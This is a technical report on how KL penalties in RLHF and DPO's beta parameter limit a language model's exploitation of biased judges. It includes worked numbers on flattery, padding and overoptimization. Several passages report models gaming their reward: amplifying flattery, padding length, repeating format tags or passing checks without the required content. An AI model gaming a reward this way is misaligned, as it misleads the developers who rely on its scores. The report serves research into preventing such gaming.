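# How KL Penalties and DPO's Beta Limit the Exploitation of Judge Biases, and Where They Fail

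## The judge, the reference model and KL divergence

After learning to write fluent answers, most large language models are trained further to produce answers that an evaluator rates highly. The evaluator either scores each answer or picks the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons to score any answer. Some developers have another language model compare the answers. In this report, a *judge* is the reward model or AI evaluator whose scores or pairwise choices supply the training signal.

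Judges measure quality imperfectly, and a model can raise its score by producing more of whatever its judge overrates. Developers limit this with a number, usually written β (beta). In online reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers and the judge scores them during training, β is the *penalty coefficient*, which multiplies a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of labeled answer pairs, β is a parameter in the loss function. The two are written β_RL and β_DPO where the distinction matters. Both come from the same objective, which has a known solution, and much of how each method handles a judge's bias follows from that solution.

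### Judge-favored features and the two rewards

A *judge-favored feature* is a property of a response that the judge rewards more than it is worth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes several: length that adds no information, bullet lists where prose would be better, needless technical jargon, and broad statements that say nothing specific. Flattery is another such feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models with answers suggested by the user, and all five measurably favored agreement with the user, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

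A judge's bias often starts in the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are overrepresented among those annotators chose, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality. People do want longer answers on some prompts, so a judge is right to give length some credit, and only the credit beyond its real worth is bias.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the *proxy reward*, which is the judge's score, from the *gold reward*, which is the quality that the score stands in for. Nobody observes the gold reward in real training, so Gao and colleagues built an artificial setting in which they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The *reward error* of a response is its proxy reward minus its gold reward, and a judge-favored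 feature is one that increases this error. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

Comparisons become scores through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

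Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring response a 62% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairwise data can never fix the zero point of the scale, because only gaps enter the formula. Adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The size of a gap has a definite meaning under this model, but not when an AI evaluator gives marks from 1 to 10 on its own scale.

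### Measuring drift from the reference model

Drift is measured from the *reference model*. This is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which the model imitates good example answers. The model being trained normally starts out identical to the reference model and then drifts from it.

For any single response, the *density ratio* compares the two models: it is the response's probability under the trained model, π(y), divided by its probability under the reference model, π_ref(y). A ratio of 3 means the trained model has become three times as likely to give that answer. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of this ratio over responses that the trained model itself produces:

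KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give the value in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The value is for a whole response unless it is divided by the number of tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time.

The order of the two models inside the brackets matters. Suppose the trained model stops giving a set of answers that held half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Every answer it still gives has a density ratio of 2, so the KL divergence averaged over its answers is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives an infinite divergence, because half of them, by probability, now have probability zero under the trained model. The first version,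 which averages over the trained model's answers, is called *reverse* KL, and the second is called *forward* KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, describes reverse KL as discouraging answers that are unlikely under the reference model and forward KL as penalizing the loss of answers the reference model would have given.

*ARMOR* (2026) goes further and claims that reverse KL penalizes only unlikely answers, never missing ones. That is slightly too strong, because the probability taken from the dropped answers moves to other answers and raises their ratios, which produces the 0.69 nats. But the penalty is small for losing so many answers. Preference training nearly always uses reverse KL, and "KL divergence" without qualification means the reverse version.

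### The objective and its solution

Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to find the model π that maximizes

J(π) = average of r(y) over π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

that is, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, averaged over prompts. The reward in this formula is the proxy reward, because the developer has no other. (The letter varies. Liu and colleagues write τ for the coefficient, and some authors use β for its inverse, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

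Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that without the penalty the best possible model gives the single top-scoring response every time, even with a flawless judge. So β serves both purposes, and a value that suits one may not suit the other.

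The best model under this objective has an exact formula. Fix one prompt and define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Put the right-hand side in place of r(y) in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

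J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The term with Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_opt is the only maximizer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result in this form, assuming that the rewards have an upper bound and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

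In words, the solution takes the reference model's distribution and multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales. For two responses to the same prompt this means

π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If one response scores β points higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

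Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. For a biased judge that reading has an uncomfortable consequence. The proxy reward is gold reward plus reward error, so the factor splits in two:

exp(proxy/β) = exp(gold/β)·exp(error/β).

The same β divides both parts of the judge's score, so raising it weakens the influence of the judge's errors and of its correct judgments in the same proportion.

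Nobody can compute π_opt directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Online reinforcement learning approaches it by sampling. The current model writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward the better ones in small steps, with the KL term subtracted from the score. DPO substitutes the rearranged formula for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry model, where log Z cancels because both responses share a prompt. It then fits the trained model to labeled pairs without sampling new responses.

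Some work limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, maximizes the expected proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below a number K, the *KL budget*. Both versions lead to the same family of models, because the solution for each β has the highest expected proxy reward possible at its KL divergence.

### A feature in one response out of five

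Suppose that 20% of the reference model's responses to a prompt open with a compliment to the user. The judge adds 0.5 to the score of each of these responses, and all the responses would otherwise score the same. The compliment doesn't make a response any better, so the 0.5 is entirely reward error. This bias is mild, since under the Bradley–Terry model the judge would pick the flattering answer over an otherwise equal one 62% of the time.

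The formula for π_opt multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.5/β). The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. At β = 1, the multiplier is 1.65 and the odds become 0.41, a 29% probability of a compliment. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), about 148, and the probability becomes 97%.

Within the flattering responses, and within the others, relative probabilities stay as they were, so the whole KL divergence comes from the change in the shares. With p for the old share and μ for the new one, Dymetman's formula for two-valued rewards gives

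KL = μ·log(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

Working this out for several values of β gives the following.

| β | Share of responses with the compliment | Density ratio of those responses | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20.8% | 1.04 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 3.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 4.87 | 1.45 |

The judge is the same in every row. It prefers the flattering answer 62 to 38, and when β is small enough, the trained model flatters almost every time. A larger β reduces the flattery, but no finite value brings its share back to the reference model's 20%, because exp(0.5/β) is always greater than one. With an infinite β, the trained model would be identical to the reference model and would have learned nothing from the judge.

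The calculation also doesn't depend on the compliment being worthless. If a correct warning about a drug interaction also appeared in 20% of responses and raised the judge's score by 0.5 points, every number in the table would be the same. A developer who picks β = 1 to hold flattery at 29% would also hold the warning at 29%.

How common a feature becomes also depends on how common it was in the reference model. At β = 0.1, the same half-point bonus takes a feature from 2% of responses to 75%, and one from 50% to more than 99%. Dymetman shows the same dependence by fixing the target rate instead of β, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. Reaching 90% valid answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. A β copied from a project with a different reference model can therefore produce quite a different outcome,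 even if the judge's scale is the same.

Apart from the half point, all responses in the example score alike, which isn't true of real judges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case, in which scores vary both among responses with a given feature and among those without it. Under a strong penalty, the change in the feature's share is roughly the covariance, across the reference model's responses, between having the feature and the judge's score, divided by β. For the compliment, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact 9. Flattery therefore increases if flattering responses score higher on average than the others. As β shrinks, the comparison shifts from average scores to averages of exp(r/β), which depend heavily on the best-scoring responses in each group. A few flattering answers with very high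 scores can then increase flattery even if most flattering answers score poorly. The paper stresses that in every case, optimization only amplifies a bias already in the learned reward.

Training also reaches π_opt only approximately. The network generates responses token by token, and there may be no setting of its weights that raises the share of compliments to 97% without changing the variety within each group. Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes the model toward a handful of high-scoring responses, because memorizing a few is much easier than reweighting them all in proportion. This is a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. If he is right, the lower end of the table understates how much the model changes, because a model that repeats three flattering answers has also lost most of the variety in its responses.

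## The KL penalty in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning subtracts the KL penalty from the judge's score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used this penalty to train GPT-2 against a reward model, and later work on RLHF kept the formula. In this section, β means β_RL.

### One training step

The model receives a prompt x and samples a response y, token by token. The judge reads the finished response and gives it a score r(x, y). The training program then subtracts β times the log density ratio:

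R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log density ratio is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a response opens with "Great", and the trained model gives that token a probability of 0.30 while the reference model gives it 0.10. The token contributes log 3, or 1.10. Suppose also that the trained model gives one later token half the probability that the reference model does, which contributes −0.69, and that the two models give every other token the same probability. The sum is 0.41, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.04 points from the response's reward. A token or a whole response can have a negative log ratio, which adds a small bonus to the reward, but the KL divergence is the average log ratio over the trained model's responses and is never negative.

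PPO, the usual algorithm, then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The judge's score covers the whole response, while the penalty is computed for each token. A token can affect its own penalty and those of later tokens, but not those of earlier ones.

The deduction grows as the model drifts, which eventually halts the drift. The earlier compliment, for example, adds half a point to the score. At β = 1, flattering responses end up 1.46 times as likely as before and lose 0.38 points, while the other responses become less likely and gain 0.12. This half-point difference cancels what the judge added, so a compliment no longer raises the net reward.

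In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to evaluate only the style of a text, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They fixed the scale on which β acts by normalizing the judge's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses.

### KL per response and KL per token

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. An average divergence of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 10 nats per response, so a reported KL value means little unless it is labeled as per token or per response.

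*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, averages the log ratios over the length of the response instead of summing them, which has the same effect as dividing β by the response length. For a 200-token response with a total log ratio of 10 nats and β = 0.1, summing subtracts 1 point from the reward, while averaging subtracts 0.005.

If the model then adds 200 tokens of padding on which it and the reference model agree, the sum stays at 10 nats but the average halves. With an averaged penalty, a model can therefore reduce the penalty on its drift by writing more. If the judge also overrates length, the score and the penalty both favor padding.

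### Fixed coefficients, adaptive coefficients and early stopping

With a fixed β, the developer sets the exchange rate between reward and KL divergence and accepts whatever divergence results. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary:

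e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

new β = old β·(1 + 0.1·e).

If the target is 8 nats and the model has reached 12, the relative error of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so β rises by the maximum of 2%. If the model is at 7.2 nats, β falls by 1%. At 2% per update, β takes about 35 updates to double, so the controller corrects a sudden jump in KL slowly.

An adaptive coefficient removes the dependence on the judge's scale. If every score doubled, the controller would raise β until the divergence returned to its target. But according to the documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, the controller also lowers β when the measured KL is below the target, which lets the model stray further. The controller can't distinguish useful drift from exploitation, so if the target were 8 nats and a model had learned everything useful at 4, the penalty would keep weakening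 until the divergence reached 8.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows an adaptive KL controller reacting late. With a coefficient that started at 0.05, the reward began to fall partway through training, because the model had already drifted so far that the growing KL term outweighed the reward model's score. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward model score, but at a much higher divergence.

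With early stopping, the developer leaves the objective unchanged, monitors the divergence or, better, an independent measure of quality, and ends training at a chosen point. Without a penalty, the policy is still changing at that point, whereas a penalized run can settle at a balance between score and penalty. Developers also combine early stopping with a penalty. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive coefficient and discarded every run that finished above a divergence of 20, because in its authors' experience larger values came with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

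Replacing the reference model during training also loosens the penalty. Suppose the developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model, and trains again. Each round multiplies a response's probability by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply it by exp(k·r/β), the same as a single round with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and confirms it for the reward model's score. But the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β. The formula for the optimum can't explain this difference, so the path of training must matter as well as the strength of the penalty.

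### How the estimate of KL changes the penalty

Nobody can compute the KL divergence of whole responses exactly, because it is an average over every possible response. Training programs estimate it from samples. Write q for π_ref(y)/π(y), the density ratio turned upside down. Three estimators are in common use:

- K1 = −log q, the plain log density ratio.
- K2 = ½·(log q)².
- K3 = q − 1 − log q.

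The K1 and K3 estimators both equal the true KL divergence on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. K2 is slightly biased, but its average is close to the true value when the two models are similar.

A program can subtract any of these numbers from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss and let automatic differentiation compute the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) made the loss version popular. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

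The two placements sound interchangeable, but they are not. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the difference to the gradient, the direction in which the update changes the model's weights. The KL divergence depends on the trained model twice, through how often each response occurs and through the value of the log ratio for each response. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

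gradient of KL = average of ∇K + average of K·∇log π(y),

where K is K1 or K3 and ∇ means the derivative with respect to the weights. Putting K in the loss supplies the first part, and putting it in the reward supplies the second.

Putting K1 in the loss produces no average pull toward the reference model at any β, even though the program prints a KL value and multiplies it by β. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so differentiating log π(y) − log π_ref(y) leaves only ∇log π(y). This gradient averages to zero because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. The loss in *CatalyticMLLM* contains a length-averaged K1 term. If the code differentiates that term as written, the reference model has no influence on the update.

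Tang and Munos show that K3 in the loss restrains the model with the wrong divergence. Its average gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the reverse KL in the objective. The effect comes entirely from the term q − 1, which the estimator includes only to reduce noise. They call this effect incidental and treat the implementation as a bug. K2 is a slightly biased estimator of the KL value, but it gives exactly the right gradient when used in the loss.

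In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. The table lists their results and the divergence that each version penalizes when the whole response is treated as a single choice. The divergence for K3 in the reward is derived by subtracting K3's loss gradient from the full gradient.

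| Estimator and position | What the update penalizes on average | Training result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Partial or complete collapse |

The last row may explain why those runs collapsed. The minus sign turns forward KL into a bonus, which grows without limit as the trained model becomes less likely to give answers that the reference model would give. The two divergences nearly cancel when the trained model is close to the reference model, leaving almost no penalty, and the bonus can exceed the penalty when it is further away. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the bias and noise of the gradient.

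Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were about 16% on mathematics and 4% on the questions outside it.

The choice of divergence also changes how far a given β holds back a judge-favored feature. With forward KL, the best model has probabilities π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes them add up to one. For the compliment that starts at 20% and earns half a point, the two penalties give these shares:

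| β | Compliments with reverse KL | Compliments with forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 85% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The two columns nearly agree under a strong penalty, but under a weak one forward KL preserves far more of the unflattering answers. Real K3 losses work token by token, so the second column is only a rough guide to them. Tang and Munos saw the same pattern in training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar results because the model stayed close to its reference. When they tried to pull an 8-billion-parameter model toward a distant 70-billion-parameter reference, K3 in the loss barely moved it closer.

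Token-by-token losses also omit part of the gradient, even if each token's divergence estimate is correct, because each token affects what comes later. For example, once a response has opened with a compliment, its next sentences may differ from anything the reference model would write. A loss that adds up separate token divergences penalizes the opening only for the drift at that position, not for its effect on later drift. In the tests with the 70-billion-parameter reference model, gradients that accounted for the whole sequence reduced the divergence faster.

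Other recent work tries to make the estimates less noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimator that calculates the divergence at each position over all possible next tokens, not just the sampled one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calculates it exactly only for the k most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. Leaving out the other tokens entirely avoids that sampling noise but introduces an error that more samples don't reduce, so it is better only for small batches. For diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with K2.

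To reuse a published value of β, one also needs to know which KL estimator the recipe used, whether the penalty was in the reward or the loss, and whether it was summed or averaged over tokens.

### What the penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiment

None of this shows whether a correctly applied penalty protects quality. Testing that requires knowing the gold reward. Gao and colleagues created an artificial setting in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the gold reward. This model also labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then used PPO to train a language model against each proxy while tracking the proxy and gold rewards.

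The gold reward rose and then fell as the model drifted. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the reference model's gold reward set to zero, this curve fitted the reinforcement learning runs well:

gold reward = d·(a − b·log d).

Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is not the penalty coefficient. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If gold reward peaked at 20 nats, the model would be no better than its starting point at about 148 nats. The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small d.

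Larger proxy models had a smaller b and about the same a, so the gold reward peaked at a higher divergence. Of the models being trained, the one with 6 billion parameters improved less than the one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

The researchers set the penalty to zero for most of these runs. In a separate experiment they varied it, using a trained model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run but no measurable gain in gold reward. The formula for π_opt predicts a more efficient increase in proxy reward, but in this experiment the additional proxy reward was all reward error.

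Gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence whatever the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model kept moving along the curve after gold reward had peaked, and gold reward fell. Adding a penalty slowed the model until it settled at some point on the curve. Stopping the unpenalized run at that point would have given the same gold reward, which is why Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping.

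The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. This indirectly slows drift from the starting point, so even the "unpenalized" runs were somewhat restrained. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the researchers couldn't say why. A reward model is also only a stand-in for people, and its errors may resemble those of a proxy trained on its labels.

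The penalty can still be useful in ordinary training, despite this experiment. Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is, and a developer without a gold reward sees only a proxy score that keeps rising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, compared KL coefficients using human ratings. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This fits Gao and colleagues' curve if the run without a penalty went past its peak and the run with a coefficient of 2 barely changed the initial policy.

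### Dropping the penalty when answers are checkable

Much recent reinforcement learning trains models to reason on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer and no learned judge is needed. Several groups have removed the KL penalty in this setting. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites Yu and colleagues, who developed DAPO, an open-source system for this kind of training, among those who recommend removing the penalty to improve performance. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a lower β led to higher accuracy in both of their stable configurations.

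Liao and colleagues needed the KL penalty when they used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and video, to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in filmed rooms. They used fixed rules to compare the answers with known measurements and check their format. Training easily collapsed at β = 0, and setting β to 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that the penalty may be needed only for this kind of problem.

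A coefficient that small can hardly counterbalance the reward. A response with a log density ratio of 100 nats would lose only 0.01 points, while a correct answer earns a full point. Another explanation may be that GRPO scores each response relative to its group. If every response in a group breaks the required format and earns zero, the reward provides no gradient. The KL term is then the only part of the objective that pulls the model back toward well-formed answers, and it can do so however small β is.

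The penalty can also stabilize training when the responses come from an older version of the model, as happens in large systems that save time by generating and training simultaneously. In such asynchronous runs, Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, at β = 0.005, stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty. Dymetman points out that with β = 0 the objective doesn't depend on the original model, so training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new task doesn't use.

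These are reasons to keep a small penalty even with a perfect checker. The argument for removing it depends on the checker's accuracy. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is as accurate on a strange response as on an ordinary one, so the reward error stays near zero however far the model drifts. A high score still means a correct answer, though drift may reduce variety or weaken other skills.

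A learned judge's accuracy, by contrast, is known only for responses like those in its training data, and the model's responses become less like these as it drifts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length and keeps doing so even when extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen trained models write very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. As β approaches zero, π_opt concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward, which are correct answers when the reward comes from a reliable checker but may be the most overrated ones when it comes from a learned judge.

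Checkable rewards do not always qualify for the exemption either. Liao and colleagues' format rule required the model to describe what it observed before answering, but the model sometimes passed the check without including a description. When they added a reward for length, some responses repeated the formatting tags. The default coefficient in these experiments was the same 0.0001 that had prevented collapse. The correctness rules may have been sound, but the format and length rules, like a flawed judge, could reward bad responses.

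A developer can also update the judge instead of keeping the model close to the judge's training data. Throughout training, Ziegler and colleagues collected new human labels on the model's latest responses and retrained the reward model on them. In one summarization task, labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time, but on the simpler style tasks the two approaches did about equally well. New labels correct the judge's mistakes about unfamiliar responses, but not the labelers' own biases. The summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that these models scored well partly because the labelers relied on simple rules of thumb.

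## The beta parameter in DPO

In this section, β means β_DPO. Its effect follows from the DPO loss. It can't work by subtracting a penalty from a score, as in online reinforcement learning, because DPO uses no scores during training.

### Deriving the loss

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response y_w that the judge chose and a response y_l that it rejected. As described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rearranged formula for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves only log density ratios. They then put the model being trained in place of π_opt and looked for the weights that make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. Write Δ for the *margin*, the gap between the two log density ratios:

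Δ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

The loss for one pair is then

DPO loss = −log σ(β·Δ).

The *implicit reward* of a response is β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). DPO fits it to the labels just as one would fit a reward model's scores, except that each implicit reward also measures how much the response's probability has changed from the reference model. This form rules out almost no reward functions. Under mild assumptions, Rafailov and colleagues show that for any reward function there is a model whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, which pairwise data can't detect. If the labels favor flattery, a reward model learns to give flattering responses higher scores, while DPO directly raises their probability relative to the reference model.

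### Beta as the scale of a target margin

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β·σ(−β·Δ)·[∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

A training step moves against this gradient, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−β·Δ) is the probability the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and about 0.05 once β·Δ reaches 3. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

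Neither formula involves sampling from the trained model or measuring its KL divergence from the reference model. For each pair, the only inputs from the reference model are its log probabilities for y_w and y_l. The loss includes no other responses, so probability can move to responses outside the data.

To see what β does, suppose the judge compares the same two responses many times and picks y_w with probability p. The average loss is lowest when σ(β·Δ) = p, or

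Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which the best predictor of a preference is its log-odds. If the judge prefers y_w 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and the target margin is 1/β. That is 10 nats at β = 0.1, which multiplies the odds of y_w against y_l by about 22,000, and 2 nats at β = 0.5, which multiplies them by 7.4. So β sets how far apart the density ratios must be for a given strength of preference.

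A model can reach a wide margin with a small KL divergence by making the rejected response almost impossible. In the earlier example, the judge picks the response with the compliment 62% of the time, which gives a target margin of 5 nats at β = 0.1. If DPO reaches this target on every pair, it arrives at the same solution as online reinforcement learning, where the KL divergence was only 1.45 nats. The log density ratio is 1.6 for responses with a compliment and −3.4 for the others, a difference of 5 nats, but the KL divergence averages this ratio over what the trained model writes, which nearly always includes a compliment.

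DPO also removes one difficulty of the online penalty, whose effect depends on the scale of the judge's scores. DPO doesn't use the scores, so the consistency of the labels sets the scale instead. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives β_DPO as the KL coefficient of the online objective divided by the annotators' noise scale. If a judge's choices become noisier and every log-odds value halves, the target margins halve too, even though β hasn't changed.

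### Labels that never vary

A judge whose choices become less noisy has the opposite effect, and in the extreme case β stops mattering. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the argument:

1. The loss is lowest when β·Δ equals the log-odds of the label.
2. If the judge always picks y_w, then p = 1 and the log-odds are infinite.
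3. Because β is finite, β·Δ can be infinite only if Δ is.
4. The reference model gives both responses some probability, so an infinite Δ means that the trained model never produces y_l.

This holds at both β = 0.01 and β = 100. The objective DPO is derived from would still keep the model near its reference if the rewards were finite, but unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap.

Unanimous labels aren't rare, because a pair with only one label is unanimous by definition. Collecting more labels per pair only partly helps. If 80% of raters prefer y_w, three raters will still all agree 52% of the time.

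Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one label per pair, with *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *a* beating *c*. After 18,000 updates, DPO gave all the probability to *a* at every regularization strength they tried. In a related example, DPO reduced the probability of a response that never won to zero, also at every strength. They consider the second problem more common in real data, because many responses never win when there are few labels.

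Unanimous labels lead to infinite margins only if some ranking fits them all. If a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a, the three margins must add up to zero, and the best fit is a margin of zero for every pair. Wills and colleagues study this restriction. It causes an error whenever the log-odds around a triangle of responses don't add up to zero, and a larger network can't remove that error.

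The argument also needs qualifying for language models, because it assumes each response's probability can be set separately, whereas a network computes them all with the same weights. Suppose the flattering response wins in 62 of 100 pairs, each labeled once. A model that reacts only to flattery can't fit all 100 labels, and its best margin is again 0.5/β. The margin can grow without limit only if the model also learns to tell the 62 pairs from the other 38, either from real differences between the responses or by memorizing the pairs. Repeated passes over a small dataset make memorization easier.

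Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that online reinforcement learning holds up better than DPO on the same unanimous labels because its reward model underfits. Developers regularize reward models, which keeps their scores finite, and a finite score can move the trained model only a finite distance. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### Finite target margins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed margin:

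IPO loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5 nats. Going past it raises the loss, so the gradient pulls the model back. If two responses start out equally likely and y_w is always preferred, IPO's optimal model produces y_w with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal model produces y_w 100% of the time at all three values of β.

Label smoothing also keeps the target finite. The cDPO variant, one of the losses Kruzhilov compares, treats a fraction ε of the labels as wrong, so the margin stops at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β even if y_w wins every time. The table gives the best-fitting margins for a single pair at β = 0.1, in nats.

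| How often the judge picks y_w | DPO | cDPO with ε = 0.1 | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 21 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 22 | 5 |

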